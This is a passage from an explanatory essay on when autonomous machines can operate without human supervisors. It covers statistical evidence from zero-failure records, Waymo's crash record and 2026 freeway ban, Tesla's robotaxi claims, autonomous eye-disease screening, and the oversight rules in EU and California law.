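Finally, the company needs evidence that the machine is safe enough. Developers of driverless cars present this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, backed by test results. Waymo says it uses its safety case to decide whether to release a system, then uses crash statistics to check that decision. That order makes sense, because a new system has no crash record. But outsiders can check public crash reports much more easily than a company's internal tests.

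The more harm a machine's failure could cause, the more evidence is needed before it works without a supervisor. A packing robot that fails once in 100 boxes may be good enough, but a car that hit a pedestrian once in 100 trips would be intolerable.

### The rule of three

A record with no failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. Suppose a machine fails in each trial with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is:

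(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this equal to 5% and solve for *p*. When *n* is large, the answer is close to:

*p* = 3 / *n*

If the true rate were any higher, the chance of a perfect record would be less than 5%. This calculation is called the rule of three, and its result is a 95% upper limit.

After 100 perfect trials, like those of the HIL-SERL robots, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 3,000, it could be as high as 0.1%. The rule of three is less accurate for small samples. For the surgical robot's eight successes, it gives an upper limit of 37.5%, while the exact limit is 31%.

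Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, applied this calculation to road deaths. The American rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so an automated fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

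A large fleet can now do it much faster. At the four million miles a week that Waymo reported in February 2026, it would take about 16 months. But the rule only applies if the machine and its surroundings stay the same, and a company may update its software many times in 16 months.

Koopman argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if the cars' failure to stay stopped for school buses was new in autumn 2025, earlier miles with different software were a poor guide to that hazard. Waymo's recall filing supports this by tracing the problem to an August 2025 update. Waymo responds that it tests every new version before release, and that dividing its miles by software version would leave too few for useful crash statistics. Both points are reasonable, but together they mean that the crash record alone can't establish that the latest version is safe.

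The upper limit also rises once failures occur. It is about 4.7 / *n* after one failure and 7.8 / *n* after three.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares their number of crashes with the number average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas. The first three rows below are calculated from its published differences and percentages.

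| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Chance can't plausibly explain a difference this large. With three serious crashes, the 95% upper limit on the serious crash rate is about 0.03 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. The counts include crashes that were another driver's fault, which may be why the improvement is smaller for rear-end crashes.

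Some choices in the comparison favour Waymo, but not by enough to reverse the result. The human injury figure is adjusted for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The human average also includes drivers who are drunk, tired or on the phone, so Waymo's advantage over a sober, attentive driver is probably smaller.

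Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than the newest human-driven vehicles, which have better safety features than older ones.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also favours Waymo, whose cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers of the kind that people would typically report to police (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Carrier Management (2026) reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, at a rate that varied by city. It was 76% lower than for human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin it was 4% higher, based on a small sample.

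Neither comparison shows whether Waymo prevents deaths. Its mileage almost equals RAND's 275 million, but that figure applies only to a record with no deaths, and Waymo doesn't publish deaths separately. It says it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths. Its comparison also excludes freeways, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

The record also reflects the work of remote agents, roadside crews and the people who suspend service in bad conditions. It is good evidence for removing the driver, but it can't show how the cars would perform without these other workers.

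### The freeway ban and the November recalls

Waymo had been having trouble with freeway closures since spring. The first half of this timeline comes from its filing with NHTSA:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix; Waymo restricts freeway driving, then makes operational changes |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area; Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
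| 16–29 June | Waymo updates the software, and begins returning to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October–6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls |

The June update was meant to help the cars recognise construction zones and slow down when they might be in one. The later incidents show that it didn't solve the problem, though it may have reduced it. Judging whether it did would require knowing how many closures the cars met before and after the update.

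KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the November order came after three cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The DMV also cited the car that tried to pass a police rolling roadblock. It called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said the restriction would stay until Waymo showed it had fixed the problem. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide.

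One of the recalls covers closed freeway lanes. Waymo was still developing a fix in late November, and its interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. The other covers police officers directing traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), this second recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions, but then its view of the officer was temporarily blocked. Waymo had finished the software update for this problem on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

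### How both can be true

Waymo's cars can crash much less often than human drivers and still be too dangerous to allow on freeways. The crash comparison covers surface streets through June, while the ban concerns freeways in the autumn. Even if the comparison covered those freeways, it wouldn't count the 11 closed-lane incidents as crashes, because none caused a collision.

An average can also hide a rare danger. Suppose a car crashes 95% less often than a person on 99.9% of its miles, but 20 times as often on the other 0.1%, where workers have closed a lane. Its overall crash rate, relative to a person's, is:

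0.999 × 0.05 + 0.001 × 20 ≈ 0.07

That is still 93% lower. People on the road are much safer overall, but workers in the closed lane are in far more danger. A regulator can reasonably protect those workers without disputing the average, especially when the company can remove the hazard by using other roads.

Barring the cars from freeways is a form of human oversight, even though nobody watched each car more closely after the ban. People looked at a pattern of errors and decided where the cars could no longer drive. Waymo had done the same after the flood incident in April.

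This kind of oversight is more reliable than watching a screen because it doesn't depend on anyone reacting in seconds. But it takes effect only after something has gone wrong, and people can reopen the domain too soon. Waymo returned to freeways in June and had to leave again in November. According to Nusca, it still tests there with specialists behind the wheel, so the supervisor has returned to the car in the part of the domain where the evidence proved too weak.

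### Tesla's unsupervised service

Tesla began its robotaxi service in June 2025 with a person supervising each car, and has since removed the supervisor from many of them. In July 2026 it reported more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that the total had passed one million by 3 September.

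"Unsupervised" here means no safety monitor is in the car. Someone may still be watching from a distance, and Tesla's remote agents can drive a stuck car at low speed.

The July claim of no "notable" incidents in 380,000 miles is weaker than it sounds. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a rate as high as 7.9 incidents per million miles. The human benchmark that Waymo uses for Austin, where much of Tesla's service runs, is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would average about 1.2 injury crashes over the same distance and have a 29% chance of none. Their chance of having no serious-injury crashes would be about 94%. Tesla's record was good, but average human drivers could easily have matched it. It is also unclear what counts as "notable".

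Later figures don't give a crash rate either. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) covers the first two months of Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, a Turkish report on the same crashes, four happened in driverless service at about 8 km/h or less. The two that caused injuries happened during faster tests with a driver. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many miles the Cybercabs drove in each mode.

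Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles in December 2026, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the total may include supervised driving.

Federal crash data can't show what share of Tesla's remote takeovers end in a crash, because companies file these reports only after a crash. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, found five crashes with a remote operator in control, and reports that every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision. But successful takeovers wouldn't appear there. Five crashes would be alarming in 50 takeovers but not in 50,000, and Tesla hasn't published the total.

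Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout* that NHTSA said in September it was evaluating the Cybercab's introduction. Until Tesla publishes unsupervised miles and crashes on the same basis as Waymo, outsiders can't tell whether Tesla's cars are safer than human drivers.

### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Some medical tools also make decisions without a supervisor. Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and people may lose their sight without timely treatment. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to screen for this damage without a doctor interpreting the images.

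A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs both eyes. If the tool detects more than mild disease, it refers the patient to an eye doctor. If not, it recommends another test in 12 months. If the photographs aren't good enough, its safe fallback is to give no diagnosis, and the patient needs new photographs or a doctor's examination.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of the system at ten US sites, with 819 patients in the main analysis. The system detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. It could analyse the images of about 96% of patients.

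Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. At those rates, the tool refers 87 of them, along with 84 people who don't need treatment. An eye doctor then examines all 171, but nobody examines the 829 people who test negative, 13 of whom have the disease.

Working without a supervisor is more acceptable here than in a car because the disease usually develops slowly and next year's test may catch what this one missed. That depends on patients coming back and on the tool not missing disease in the same eye again for the same reason.

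The strongest argument for the tool is that many patients never see an eye doctor. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf et al., 2024) reports a trial that randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 to AI screening during a clinic visit or to the usual referral for an eye examination. Everyone in the AI group completed the screening, compared with 22% of the referral group.

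But only 16 of the 25 people with an abnormal AI result later saw an eye doctor. Removing the doctor from the screening made it much easier to get, but somebody still has to make sure that patients with abnormal results see a doctor afterwards.

### What the law requires

Laws on autonomous machines generally allow them to run without a person watching continuously, as long as someone can intervene and a company remains responsible.

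| Rule | Main requirement for oversight | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People must be able to oversee, override and stop a high-risk system | Originally from August 2026; amendments move this to December 2027 or later |
| EU Machinery Regulation | A supervisor must be able to monitor and stop an autonomous mobile machine remotely | From 20 January 2027 |
| California's driverless vehicle rules | The car must stay in its approved domain and reach a safe fallback state | Already in force, with police notices since July 2026 |

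Article 14 covers systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or deciding on public benefits. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks and level of autonomy, so a company could argue that some tools need only occasional checks. For certain uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

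The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the start date to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to cars, which have their own EU approval rules.

Where relevant, the Machinery Regulation requires an autonomous mobile machine to send a remote supervisor enough information to follow its work, and to alert them to dangers that need their intervention. The supervisor must be able to stop the machine or move it to a safe position. The machine must not run when this supervisory function is off. A warehouse cart can therefore work without anyone watching each movement, as long as a supervisor is available to intervene.

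California issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and public service. The manufacturer must certify that its cars can't drive themselves outside their approved domain. The state's 2026 rules also require 50,000 test miles in each testing phase for ordinary cars. By the rule of three, a system that fails once every 17,000 miles on average could still complete that distance without a failure, so the requirement can exclude obviously unready systems but can't show that a system is safe.

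Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Before that, officers had no driver to give a ticket to.

### Should the supervisor go?

Supervisors miss errors and interrupt good runs, and their time costs money that a clinic or a factory could use elsewhere.

Waiting to release a machine can also cause harm. By Waymo's figures, its cars prevent about three injury crashes for every million miles they drive in place of people. Waymo cites modelling by RAND in which releasing cars that are only slightly safer than people prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

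That argument assumes that the cars are safer from the start and that the company will find and fix the remaining dangers. Koopman doubts that companies can be trusted to do this alone. He roughly estimates that Waymo's cars broke school-bus rules perhaps ten times as often as human drivers, and he counts two failed attempts to fix the problem. He argues that a human driver with dozens of such violations would probably lose their licence, whereas Waymo kept operating.

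The case for removing supervisors is strongest where they have to watch every movement, which people do badly. It is much weaker where they are only on call, and it gives no reason to stop reviewing what the machines do, because a car that misclassifies a closed lane as open doesn't send a request for help.

Who can order the machines to stop, and when, is still in dispute. Koopman reports that the Austin school district asked Waymo to suspend its service while school buses were running, and that Waymo refused. He suggests a system like the penalty points on a human driver's licence, in which repeated violations lead to a suspension or a smaller operating domain.

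If such a limit were agreed in advance, the decision to stop would depend less on the judgement of a company that loses money by stopping. On freeways, for example, the rule might have been that three closed-lane incidents after a fix would suspend driverless trips there until the regulator approved their return. Waymo had eight between 1 October and 6 November, and stopped nationwide only after California's order.
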